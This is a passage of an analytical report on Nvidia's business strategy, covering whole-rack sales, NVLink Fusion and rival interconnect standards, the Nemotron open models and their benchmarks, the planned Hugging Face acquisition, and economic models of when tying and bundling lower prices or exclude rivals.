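Selling more of the rack gives Nvidia more of each customer's budget. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity at about $18 billion for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The figure rose to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Nvidia did not separate the effect of extra parts from that of more expensive GPUs, so it is unclear how much the bundle itself adds.

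Whole systems also suit buyers who lack the staff to assemble their own. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from smaller cloud companies, industry and other enterprises grew 25%, compared with 13% from hyperscalers. Kress said these buyers have "no interest in designing their own custom silicon". A complete rack saves them work, but they also end up buying Nvidia's network cards and CPUs without comparing them with anyone else's.

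Blackwood notes that selling whole racks could also squeeze Nvidia's margins, because the parts have different cost structures. In August Kress expected gross margin to fall to 71–72% at the end of the fiscal year, mainly because of memory prices. But at a 72% margin, revenue of $40 billion per gigawatt would still leave Nvidia about $29 billion in gross profit, compared with $19 billion from Blackwell at 75%. Nvidia has both engineering and commercial reasons to sell whole racks, so its motive is difficult to infer from the design. How it treats companies that want to use only part of the system is better evidence.

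### NVLink Fusion

In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a program under which it licenses the technology other companies need to connect their own chips to NVLink. A company can attach its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs, or put its own accelerator on an NVLink network. Intel agreed in September 2025 to make CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs, as part of a deal in which Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel. In December 2025 Amazon announced that Trainium4, its next accelerator, would support NVLink Fusion. In early 2026 Nvidia added a partnership with Marvell, which designs custom chips for other companies.

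The program does open up fast links that Nvidia used to keep closed. Amazon could build a rack with its own accelerators and CPUs and connect them with these links, which Nvidia has refined over six generations. That would save Amazon years of work on switches, and every Trainium4 in the rack could replace an Nvidia GPU.

Nvidia still controls the link. It supplies the switches, decides when each new version is ready and sets the license terms, which it has not published. A customer that stops buying its GPUs may keep paying for its network. NVLink Fusion also weakens the effort to build UALink, a common alternative, since Amazon and Intel both helped found the group behind it.

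A good test of NVLink Fusion's openness is whether a direct competitor could join on similar terms. The partners Nvidia has announced mostly make CPUs, design chips to order or, like Amazon, build accelerators for their own clouds. They do not include AMD, which sells accelerators to the same customers as Nvidia. NVLink Fusion therefore appears to let selected companies supply accelerators while extending Nvidia's position in the links that connect them.

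### UALink and Ultra Ethernet

Nvidia's rivals have written two open standards. UALink connects accelerators within a group, as Nvidia's NVLink does. Ultra Ethernet connects racks across a data center, where Nvidia sells InfiniBand and its own version of Ethernet. Any member company may build products to either standard.

The UALink group, whose founders include AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft, published its first specification in April 2025. The specification allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group, far more than the 72 in Nvidia's rack. But at the start of 2026 no company was selling UALink switches in volume, and several planned to release theirs in late 2026 or later. AMD therefore designed Helios, its first full rack, to carry UALink's messages over Ethernet switches. Broadcom, an early supporter of UALink, has turned to a competing method based on Ethernet, so Nvidia's competitors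 have not settled on one way to link accelerators.

Ultra Ethernet is further along because it builds on equipment that data centers already use. Its first specification, published in June 2025, lets network cards spread one transfer over many paths and accept packets that arrive out of order, so that one congested route does not hold up thousands of chips. AMD was selling a compatible network card that year, and Broadcom announced a faster one. Nvidia has joined the Ultra Ethernet group too, and joining does it little harm because it sells Ethernet equipment itself. Its Spectrum-X Ethernet business grew 2.6 times in the year to July 2026.

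Buyers can avoid Nvidia's network between racks today, even if the racks contain Nvidia GPUs. Within a rack, the practical way to avoid NVLink is to buy another maker's accelerators, which come with that maker's links.

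## Why does Nvidia give away AI models and want to buy Hugging Face?

Nvidia makes nearly all its money from hardware, but it is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, the leading model-sharing site. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the company has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets there. Some of the models are for specialized work such as controlling robots or designing drugs. Nvidia documents its Nemotron language models in the most detail. It designs them for agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task on its own, such as fixing software bugs or searching the web.

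### The Nemotron models

Nvidia describes the main releases in the technical reports *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It lists the models' licenses in *LLM Info*.

| Model | Date of report | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | From scratch, in a higher-precision format than NVFP4 | Nvidia's own |
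| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion tokens, in NVFP4 | Nvidia's own |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion tokens, in NVFP4 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | October 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Further training of Nano | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Further training of Nemotron 3 Super | OpenMDW-1.1 |

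All five are mixture-of-experts models, so each token passes through only about a tenth of the parameters. An expert layer in Ultra, for example, has 512 sub-networks and uses 22 for each token. The GPUs do far less arithmetic than for an ordinary model of the same size, but they must still hold every parameter in memory.

The models also combine two ways of keeping track of earlier text. In an attention layer, the usual kind, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. It caches some numbers for every earlier token, so the cache grows with the conversation. A Mamba layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. An agent that works for hours builds up a very long history, and a GPU can serve more such agents at once if each needs a smaller cache. Nvidia's engineers attribute much of Nemotron's speed to this mix of layers. Another part of the speed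 comes from a small component that drafts the next few tokens, which the full model then checks in one pass. When the component in Nemotron 3.5 Super drafts seven tokens, the model accepts 4.6 of them on average.

Web pages, filtered or rewritten by other models, supplied about half of the first 15 trillion tokens in Ultra's training and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The rest included computer code, mathematics, legal texts and material in 11 languages besides English. For the later stages, which train a model to follow instructions and use tools, Nvidia relied heavily on other companies' models to write examples. It used DeepSeek-V3.2 to produce about 370,000 conversations in which an agent works on a command line, models from MiniMax and Zhipu for examples of difficult web searches, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 for examples of shorter reasoning for Nemotron 3.5. All four companies are Chinese,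 although Nvidia also used models from OpenAI and Google. Kari Briski, the Nvidia vice-president responsible for open models, called open models vital to American leadership, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026).

Nvidia publishes much more than most developers of open-weight models, who release the parameters but little of the training data. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release the training recipes and over 10 trillion tokens of data. For Nemotron 3.5, it generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages. It is releasing the full collection, though it set aside only 10 billion tokens of its own training run for Indian-language text.

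OpenMDW, a permissive license that the Linux Foundation developed for AI models, lets users modify the models and sell what they build. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes one such adaptation, a version of Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh speakers and British users. Its developers trained it on about 712 million tokens, roughly 1/35,000 of the number Nvidia used to train the original. That made the work affordable for a small team that could not have paid for the original training.

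### How they compare with other open models

When Nvidia released Ultra in June 2026, the model scored higher than any other American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Other open models already did better on some tests. Ultra completed 56.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the best of six rivals that Nvidia tested completed 67.2%.

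Nemotron 3.5 Super beat Ultra on several tests in October with less than a quarter of the active parameters, but the Chinese companies had also improved their models. Nvidia ran the following comparison itself, with the same settings for each model.

| Benchmark (score, %) | What it tests | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing faults in real software | 51.8 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
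| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks on a command line | 60.7 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 78.9 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.5 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| GraphWalks | Tracing connections through very long inputs | 89.7 | 76.2 | 65.4 | 88.4 |
| AA-Omniscience | Not inventing answers | 70.0 | 58.7 | 4.1 | 69.8 |

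Nemotron 3.5 Super beat all the other companies' models on only two of the 39 scores Nvidia reported. The comparison also leaves out the largest open models, including Kimi K3, which Nvidia had used as a teacher model. Based on ability alone, few developers would have a reason to choose Nemotron over the best Chinese models.

Nemotron compares better on speed. On a single Blackwell GPU, Nemotron 3.5 Super produced 1.9 times as many tokens per second as Qwen3.8 Flash-Next while giving each user at least 50 tokens a second. If the two models wrote equally long answers, Nemotron would fix about 1.6 times as many SWE-bench Pro faults per GPU-hour. But it would leave 48% of the faults unfixed, compared with 40% for Qwen, so a company whose engineers have to deal with the failures might prefer Qwen.

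Nvidia used vLLM to serve all the models in that speed test. Its earlier claim that Ultra had 1.6 to 5.9 times the throughput of three Chinese models is harder to interpret. Nvidia ran Ultra on its own TensorRT-LLM and the others on vLLM, so some of the difference may come from the serving software.

### Which chips run them well

Nvidia validated Nemotron 3.5 Super on its own systems, from the 2020 A100 data center GPU to the newest Blackwell servers and some desktop machines. Its list of validated platforms includes no other company's chips.

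The fastest version of the model uses NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, which takes 4.5 bits per number including scaling factors. Storing most of the parameters this way shrinks the model from about 249 gigabytes to 75. On a Blackwell GPU, this version produces 2.4 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit version, and on the median benchmark it keeps 99.6% of the score.

Older Nvidia GPUs benefit less from NVFP4. Blackwell can multiply four-bit numbers directly, but on an H100 the software has to expand the parameters to 16 bits before each calculation, so the owner saves memory but doesn't get the full speedup. NVFP4 therefore gives Nvidia's existing customers a reason to buy newer GPUs, as well as making rival chips less attractive.

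No technical lock stops companies from running Nemotron on other makers' accelerators. Nvidia also publishes a 16-bit version of the model, and vLLM runs on several makers' chips. Nvidia's engineers added some of their methods for handling Mamba layers to vLLM, where rivals can study and adapt them. AMD's newest accelerators calculate in MXFP4, a four-bit format that several companies defined together, so someone could convert the 16-bit version to it.

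The conversion would take some extra training to recover lost accuracy. Nvidia's own conversion took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $6,000 at $3 an hour. Writing fast kernels for the Mamba layers on a different chip would probably cost far more in engineers' time, but a large chip maker could manage it. An operator with rival chips therefore gets Nemotron later, and the model runs slower until someone does this work.

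### The coalition and the $26 billion

Nvidia is developing the next generation of its Nemotron models with other companies. Turing Post lists eight founding members of the Nemotron Coalition: Mistral AI, Perplexity, Cursor, LangChain, Reflection AI, Sarvam AI, Black Forest Labs and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral and Nvidia are developing the base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The other members contribute data, tests and expertise for the later stages. According to Nvidia, the training takes place on its cloud service, DGX Cloud, and the resulting model will be the foundation of Nemotron 4. IT之家 reported that Databricks and several cybersecurity companies have since joined the coalition.

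On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super would come out in early 2027 and generate tokens five times as fast with "frontier accuracy". Nobody outside the coalition can check the speed and accuracy claims yet.

Members get a large model that few of them could afford to train alone. Nvidia gets data it lacks, such as data on how programmers use Cursor's coding tools or on Indian languages, Sarvam's specialty. The members' engineers also get used to Nvidia's machines and formats, though the published terms don't stop members from running the finished model elsewhere.

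Press reports often say that Nvidia will spend $26 billion on open models. The figure comes from a March 2026 Wired article based on Nvidia's annual filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, Nvidia plans to spend the money over five years, and executives confirmed this to Wired.

*Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* points out that the $26 billion is the total of Nvidia's agreements to rent cloud computing, spread over six fiscal years to 2031. In its filing, Nvidia gave the purpose only as its research and development and DGX Cloud. Its research includes chip design and driver software, and it sells some DGX Cloud capacity to customers. It seems safer to treat $26 billion as an upper limit on the computing Nvidia has rented for open models than as a budget for them.

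The commitment is still large, and it had doubled from $12.6 billion in three months. Payments peak at about $6 billion a year in fiscal 2027 and 2028, as much as Nvidia's data center business now brings in every five days. Nvidia can easily afford the models even if they earn nothing directly.

### What Nvidia gets in return

Open models can create new buyers of computing. A company that uses a closed model over the internet buys no accelerators, and the model's developer may run it on Google's or Amazon's chips. A company that downloads Nemotron needs hardware to run it, and Nvidia's systems are the obvious choice. Briski pitches Nemotron as a model that businesses can train further on their own data while keeping that data on their own premises, which fits this motive.

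But a more efficient model reduces GPU sales at first. An operator that replaced Qwen3.8 Flash-Next with Nemotron 3.5 Super would need about 53 GPUs for work that had taken 100. Nvidia would sell more GPUs only if cheaper tokens led customers to use nearly twice as many tokens. Nemotron also competes with free Chinese models, which many companies already run on Nvidia GPUs. It adds to Nvidia's sales mainly among customers who would otherwise rent a closed model, including those who refuse to use Chinese models.

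Nvidia may also be acting defensively. If DeepSeek and Alibaba began to design their models for Huawei's chips first, the most popular free models would run best on a rival's hardware. The Decoder describes Nvidia's spending as partly a response to the dominance of Chinese open models and partly a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware. However, NemoClaw, Nvidia's free program for running agents, also works without Nvidia chips.

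Nvidia also learns about its own machines by building models, as the technical reports show in detail. When its engineers trained Ultra on NVL72 racks, their software did not account for which GPUs shared a rack. It sometimes put cooperating experts in different racks, so their traffic went over the slower network instead of NVLink. Fixing this made the whole process 20% faster, and matching each program to the CPU nearest its GPUs gained another 10%. Startup on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs took 39 minutes because every machine compiled the same kernels. Storing the compiled kernels cut this to 24 seconds. Customers would have had the same problems, and Nvidia could now help fix them.

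These lessons are mostly about software and existing racks, but some could influence chip design. For example, the engineers found that updating the Mamba summaries left the GPU waiting for memory. They moved more of the calculation to the circuits that multiply matrices, which raised throughput by about 5% to 6%. A designer might conclude that future chips need faster memory or different circuits for such models. With NVFP4, though, the chip clearly influenced the model, since Nvidia built the format into Blackwell and then trained Nemotron in it.

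Training Ultra also served Nvidia's aim of making a feature of its chips, four-bit arithmetic, a common standard. Developers have good reason to hesitate before training in four-bit numbers, because small rounding errors could build up over months. Nvidia used Ultra to show that they need not hesitate. Its engineers copied the partly trained model at three points and continued training each copy in 16-bit numbers. The copies' prediction errors differed from the original's by less than 0.4% on average.

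Training broke down twice. After about 8 trillion tokens, the prediction errors suddenly rose. The engineers traced this to a shortcut unrelated to NVFP4, adding up some of the parameter changes in 16 bits instead of 32. They never found the cause of the second breakdown, at about 16 trillion tokens, but it was probably not NVFP4, because switching to 16-bit numbers did not help. They fixed it by starting to reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, earlier than planned, and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

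Publishing these details with the model reduces the risk for any developer who wants to train in NVFP4. Those developers will want Blackwell or newer GPUs, and selling those GPUs is the motive that the technical reports support best. It is less clear whether the strategy is working. In one of its speed tests, Nvidia converted most of the rival models to NVFP4 but ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in MXFP4.

Nvidia can also earn money from software sold alongside the free models. NIM, short for Nvidia Inference Microservices, packages each model with serving software and settings for particular Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia packages other companies' models too. NVIDIA's *Mistral-Nemotron Overview* describes one that Mistral built and Nvidia optimized. Developers can try the models free on Nvidia's website, under trial terms separate from the model's license. To use NIM in a business, they need a subscription to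 Nvidia AI Enterprise, which had a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year when Nvidia introduced NIM in 2024.

Subscription revenue is probably a minor motive at present. Nvidia would need subscriptions on nearly a million GPUs at that price to earn even 1% of its current data center revenue. A customer with capable engineers can also run Nemotron on vLLM for free. NIM is probably worth more to Nvidia as a convenience that keeps smaller businesses on its GPUs than as a source of income.

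### The Hugging Face agreement

Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion in cash, and employees will receive up to $1 billion in shares meant to persuade them to stay, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia's data center business brings in the total price in revenue in about 11 days.

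The deal is not complete. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was keeping to its original schedule. The deal still needs regulators' approval, and the US Justice Department has an open inquiry into Nvidia.

More than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, where users share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Many developers run downloaded models with Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library. The company works with several chip makers so that its software runs on their accelerators. In 2023, Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Nvidia invested in it at a valuation of $4.5 billion. If the sale goes through, Nvidia, the largest of these chip makers, will own a platform that its competitors partly owned.

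Huang wrote that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, approached him about a sale, and that Nvidia could improve the site's reliability, safety and tools for running models. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to buy it. Developers often choose a model before they choose the hardware to run it on, so Hugging Face reaches them early. Nvidia could use the site's records of what they search for and download to decide which kinds of model to tune its kernels for next. Buying the site also prevents any hyperscaler that makes its own accelerators from owning it.

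In the same filing, Nvidia warned investors that governments might restrict open-source models, which could harm the platform. Many of the platform's most popular models are Chinese, so a US restriction on those alone could do considerable damage.

### How far the neutrality pledge reaches

In late August, before Nvidia confirmed the deal, TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported concerns about neutrality. Huang addressed them in his announcement: "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." He added that the site would keep supporting other makers' accelerators, other clouds and models from every developer. According to secwatch.observer, the filing also includes a commitment to support other chip vendors.

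Critics object that Nvidia could keep this promise and still favor its own products. The pledge rules out a requirement but does not cover how the site ranks models, orders search results, or routes requests. Routing matters because Hugging Face offers a service that passes a developer's request to one of several outside companies, which run the model on their own machines. Some use Nvidia GPUs, and others use competing chips.

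Suppose developers send a million requests a day through this service and accept the default company for 800,000 of them. Nvidia could change the rule for picking the default, for example from the lowest price to a measure of reliability on which its own customers do well, and so redirect most of the 800,000 without requiring anyone to use its chips. The new rule might have a legitimate technical reason, which would make favoritism hard to prove. Nvidia could also assign fewer engineers to keeping Transformers fast on AMD's or Google's accelerators.

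Nvidia has a strong financial incentive to favor its own products on Hugging Face. Raising its data center sales by 1% would add about $4.3 billion a year in revenue and over $3 billion in gross profit, which is probably far more than Hugging Face earns in total. But obvious favoritism might drive away the wide range of developers who make the site valuable to Nvidia. Anyone with the right license can copy the models to another site, but the users, links and discussions would be hard to move, so Nvidia could probably favor its own products slightly without losing many people.

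Defenders of the deal reply that other open platforms did well under large owners. Microsoft bought GitHub, the code-sharing site, for $7.5 billion in 2018, and GitHub grew from 28 million users to over 100 million by 2023. In 2019, IBM paid $34 billion for Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system. Five years later, Red Hat's revenue had about doubled. Its software still runs on computers from IBM's competitors.

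Microsoft's purchase of GitHub and IBM's purchase of Red Hat show that a new owner doesn't have to ruin an open platform, but they are less reassuring about neutrality. Unless customers provide their own machines, GitHub's service for testing code runs their jobs mostly on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For its first three years, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered only models from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. Red Hat ended a popular free version of its operating system earlier than planned, and in 2023 it limited public access to the source code of its main product. None of this would have broken a promise like Huang's. Microsoft and IBM also didn't have a position in the neighboring market comparable to Nvidia's in accelerators.

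EconoTimes describes the commitment more broadly than Huang did, writing that the platform would not favor Nvidia hardware over competing chips. Such a promise would answer much of the objection if it covered defaults and rankings and outsiders could check it. Huang's announcement named no outside monitor and did not say how long the pledge would last. He resigned as chief executive ten weeks later, so his successors will decide how to interpret the pledge unless a regulator makes it a condition of approving the sale.

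## When does a bundle lower prices, and when does it keep rivals out?

Nvidia's free software and ready-made racks may both help its customers and hurt its rivals. Economists have modeled both effects, and they disagree more about which assumptions describe a real market than about the mathematics.

### Why one seller can be cheaper than two

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analyzed copper and zinc, which brass makers use together. He found that two monopolists, one for each metal, would charge more in total than a single company selling both.

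The same can happen with a chip and a software library. Suppose that neither costs anything to produce, that each is useless without the other, and that buyers want 100 − *P* systems when the total price is *P*. One company sells the chip at price *p*, and another sells the library at price *s*. The chip maker earns *p*(100 − *s* − *p*), which is highest when *p* = (100 − *s*)/2. By the same reasoning, the library's owner does best at *s* = (100 − *p*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Buyers then pay 66.7 per system and buy 33.3 systems, and each company earns 1,111.

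A single owner of both products would earn *P*(100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of 50, a quarter less than the two companies charge in total. It would sell 50 systems and earn 2,500, more than their combined 2,222.

The separate companies charge too much because neither considers what the other would gain from a price cut. If the library's owner cut its price by 1, buyers would take one more system, and the chip maker would collect 33.3 from that sale without giving up anything. In *Not Ready for Prime Time?*, a survey of the economics of bundling, Kobayashi (2005) describes the same effect when two companies each sell both parts. A company that cuts the price of one part gets all the extra sales of the other if the parts work only with others from the same maker, but some of those sales go to its competitor if buyers can mix the two companies' parts.

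If the library is free, the chip maker can charge 50 for the chip and earn the full 2,500 without owning the library. A chip maker that faces a library monopolist would therefore gain 1,389 by offering a free substitute, and should write one if doing so costs less than that. This is a good reason for Nvidia to give away libraries, and Nemotron could have a similar effect on companies that charge for closed models. But the gain depends on someone charging a high price for the complement. If ten companies sold equivalent libraries, competition would already have pushed the price close to zero.

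Bundles can also lower prices by saving costs, as the makers of AI racks say theirs do. One of Kobayashi's examples fits racks well if its two products are chips, which cost 30 to make, and network equipment, which costs 20. The example's four customers value the two products as follows.

| Customer | Value of chip | Value of network equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 |
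| 4 | 10 | 10 |

If the company sells the products separately, its best prices are 90 and 60, and its profit is 140. If it sells only a bundle, its profit is at most 130, so it has no reason to bundle. If making the two together cuts their cost from 50 to 40, the best bundle price is 115 and profit rises to 150. Customer 1 pays 115 instead of 150, and Customer 2, who bought only the network equipment before, gets both products.

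A bundle can be profitable without helping buyers. Suppose one customer values the chip at 55 and the network at 45, and another values them at 40 and 60. To sell both products to both customers separately, the company must charge 40 and 45, which brings in 170. A bundle priced at 100 brings in 200 and leaves the customers with no gain. The economist George Stigler used this reasoning to explain why film distributors sold films to television stations in blocks. Roy Kenney and Benjamin Klein later found that the distributor in the leading case broke up its blocks most often in the markets where, according to Stigler's theory, it had the most reason to keep them whole.

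### The Chicago argument

American courts long condemned tying on the theory that a monopolist could use one monopoly to gain another. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director, Richard Posner and Robert Bork, replied that a monopolist cannot collect the same monopoly profit twice.

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of computer time and ten punched cards. The cards cost 1 cent each to make, and competing companies sell them at that price, so a computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the computer time. If it makes customers buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the ten cards cost them $1 and it has to give the computer time away. It earns 90 cents either way, after the cost of making any cards it sells.

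By the same logic, a monopolist should welcome better complements from other companies, because they make customers willing to pay more for its own product. Chicago scholars concluded that companies usually tie products for other reasons, such as saving costs, protecting their reputation for quality, or charging heavy users more.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Customers cannot do without the monopolist's product, and they use the two products in fixed proportions. Many companies can make the complement equally cheaply at any scale, so the monopolist cannot drive them out. The monopoly is secure whatever happens to the market for the complement.

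### Driving out a rival that needs scale

In a 1990 *American Economic Review* paper, Whinston studied rivals that have fixed costs and so need a certain volume of sales to survive. He found that the Chicago argument still holds if the monopolist's product is essential and customers use the products in fixed proportions. It can fail if customers have an alternative to the monopolist's product, even an inferior one.

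In a numerical example, a company spends 40 to make an accelerator and 12 to make a network switch. A rival spends 10 to make an equally good switch but also has fixed costs of 1,000. Each of 1,000 buyers values a complete system at 150.

- **No other accelerator exists.** The rival sells its switch for 12, and the chip maker charges 138 for the accelerator and earns 98 per buyer. If it sold only a bundle at 150, it would also earn 98, so tying gains it nothing.
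- **Other companies sell a weaker accelerator at its cost of 40, and a system with that chip is worth 90.** The chip maker can now charge only 100 for its accelerator, and it earns 60 per buyer. The switch maker earns 2 per buyer, or 2,000, which covers its fixed costs.
- **The chip maker redesigns its products so that buyers must take both.** The rival can now sell switches only to users of the weaker accelerator, and cuts its price to 10. Those users would pay 50 for a system worth 90, so the chip maker has to lower its bundle price to 110 to keep them from choosing it. It earns 58 per buyer, slightly less than before. But the switch maker sells nothing and leaves the market.

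Once the rival has gone, no switch works with the weaker accelerator, so the chip maker can raise the bundle price to 150 and earn 98 per buyer. Each buyer's gain then falls from 38 to zero.

Tying costs the chip maker money for as long as the rival stays in the market, so the rival might wait for the chip maker to give up. Whinston therefore expected the strategy to work mainly when the tie is hard to undo, for instance when it is built into the product. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has this kind of tie, since its GPUs work only with NVLink switches. Buyers usually lose, but Whinston warned that the effect on society as a whole is unclear because a market with fewer companies spends less on fixed costs.

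The chip maker has another reason to tie its switches to its accelerators if some customers need only the switches. A switch maker that loses its AI customers may become too small to serve ordinary data centers, and the chip maker could then take over that market as well.

### Keeping out a future competitor

Tying can also protect the original monopoly. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) describes a monopolist threatened by a company that starts with a complement and later enters the monopolist's own market.

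Suppose a startup must spend 100 to develop a library. It would earn 60 from the library this year, 60 next year, and then another 20 from its own chip, for a total of 140, which covers its costs. If the dominant chip maker ties its own library to its chips this year, the startup can expect only 80, so it develops neither the library nor the chip. The chip maker may lose money on the tie this year, since its chips could have been more valuable with the startup's library.

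Waldman has said that the model partly formalizes the US Justice Department's case against Microsoft over the Netscape web browser. The department argued that browsers might become a platform for programs that did not depend on Windows. An AI equivalent would be a library or model-serving program that runs equally well on every maker's chips.

### Leaving an entrant too few customers

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) models an incumbent that sells two products, A and B, and an entrant that can make only one of them. Buyers' values for A and B are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Production costs nothing, but entry has a fixed cost. The incumbent sets its prices first and cannot change them.

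If the incumbent sells A and B separately, it charges 0.5 for each. Half the buyers take each product, so it earns 0.25 on each. An entrant that sells B for slightly less than 0.5 takes all the incumbent's B customers and earns almost 0.25.

Now suppose the incumbent sells only a bundle, at a price of 1. Half the buyers value A and B together at more than 1, so it still earns 0.5. An entrant that sells B at price *p* attracts only buyers who value B at more than *p* and A at less than 1 − *p*, the extra cost of the bundle over B alone. These buyers are a share (1 − *p*)² of the total, so the entrant earns *p*(1 − *p*)². Its earnings peak at 4/27, or about 0.148, when *p* is one third. An entry cost of 0.2, which would not have stopped the entrant before, now keeps it out.

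Without the bundle, the incumbent could deter this entrant only by charging about 0.28 for each product, which would cut its earnings from 0.5 to 0.4. It also does not need to commit to the bundle, because if an entrant came in anyway at a price of one third, the incumbent would earn 0.278 from the bundle, compared with 0.25 from selling A alone.

Deterring entry does not necessarily hurt buyers in this model. Kobayashi uses a bundle price of 0.80, close to the most profitable one. At that price, 68% of buyers take the bundle, and an entrant could earn only about 0.105. Buyers' total gain, which is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay, is 0.285, compared with 0.25 under separate prices with an entrant. The economist Timothy Brennan found that total welfare is lower when products are separate and entry occurs than in almost any alternative.

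That result depends heavily on the assumption that the incumbent never changes its prices. The entrant charges almost 0.5 for B, so buyers hardly benefit from its entry. If the incumbent responded by cutting its price for B to 0.3, buyers would gain 0.37, more than they would from the bundle. But an entrant that expected such a cut might stay out.

Larger bundles may be harder to compete with. Nalebuff (2000) found in *Competing Against Bundles* that, for complements, a bundle seller's advantage over companies that each sell one part grows with the number of parts. With four or more parts, the bundle seller also earns more than it would by selling them separately. An NVL72 has more than four kinds of part.

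### Shared software and competing buyers

More recent models don't depend on the rival leaving the market. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) studies products that become more useful as more people use them. Software libraries are an example, because developers share code and advice.

Suppose one developer values a company's chip at 15 more than the next best chip, and another values it at 10 more. The company's own library is worth 1 to each developer, and a rival's is worth 2. Either library is worth 2 more if both developers use it. If the company sells the chip alone for 10 more than the next best one, both developers buy it and choose the rival's library. The company earns 20 from its chip's advantage.

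If the chip maker sells its chip and library only as a bundle, at a premium of 10.5, the first developer gains 5.5 from the bundle even if the second doesn't use the library. The rival's library would be worth at most 4 to the first developer, even if it were free and the second used it too, so the first takes the bundle. The second developer then does the same, because it gains 2.5 from the bundle and only 2 from using the rival's library alone. The chip maker earns 21, and the rival's better library loses all its users. Choi and colleagues found that this effect weakens if developers use both libraries but persists as long as some use only one.

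Cloud companies raise a different problem because they buy the same equipment and compete with each other. In *Anticompetitive Bundling when Buyers Compete*, de Cornière and Taylor showed that a seller can profit by making all of them use a worse component. Suppose two cloud companies each earn 10 if both use a rival's better network, and 9 if both use the chip maker's own. A company earns 5 if it has the worse network and its competitor has the better one. If the companies can choose their network, each will pay the rival up to 5 to avoid falling behind, which may leave only 5 for the chip maker. If the chip maker sells its chips only in a bundle with its own network, neither company can fall behind, and the chip maker can charge each of them 9.

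This works only if suppliers negotiate prices in secret and the maker of the better network would have kept much of the value it created. When suppliers make public offers, the Chicago argument holds. The mechanism is strongest for products that are useless without each other, where Posner and Whinston thought harmful tying was least likely. Making a rival's network work slightly worse with the chips can be profitable for the same reason.

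### Free products and discounts

A company can keep rivals out without refusing to sell anything separately. In *Tied and True Exclusion*, Nalebuff (2005) imagines that Microsoft sells Windows for 100 and that it and a rival each sell a media player for 1. If Microsoft makes its player free and raises the price of Windows to 101, customers pay the same total, and the rival can't sell a player at any price. Customers may be worse off later if rivals stop developing media players or a new operating system has no media player available.

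Discounts can have a similar effect even when customers gain immediately. Suppose a buyer wants 20 switches and, at a price of *p* per chip, 100 − *p* chips. Chips cost nothing to make, and any company can make a switch for 10. The chip maker charges 50, sells 50 chips and earns 2,500. It then offers chips at 49 to buyers who also buy all 20 switches from it at 11 each. The buyer saves 50 on the 50 chips it was already buying and pays 20 more for switches. The chip maker earns 2,499 on chips and 20 on switches. A competing switch maker would have to charge less than 8.50 to win the order, so even one that could make switches for 9 would lose it.

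Nalebuff considers such offers harmful despite the immediate gains, because they exclude equally efficient rivals and because the monopolist could charge a fixed fee instead. Kobayashi replies that the chip maker does not need to drive out other switch makers. It could buy their switches and resell them, and would prefer to if theirs were cheaper.

### Evidence from Intel

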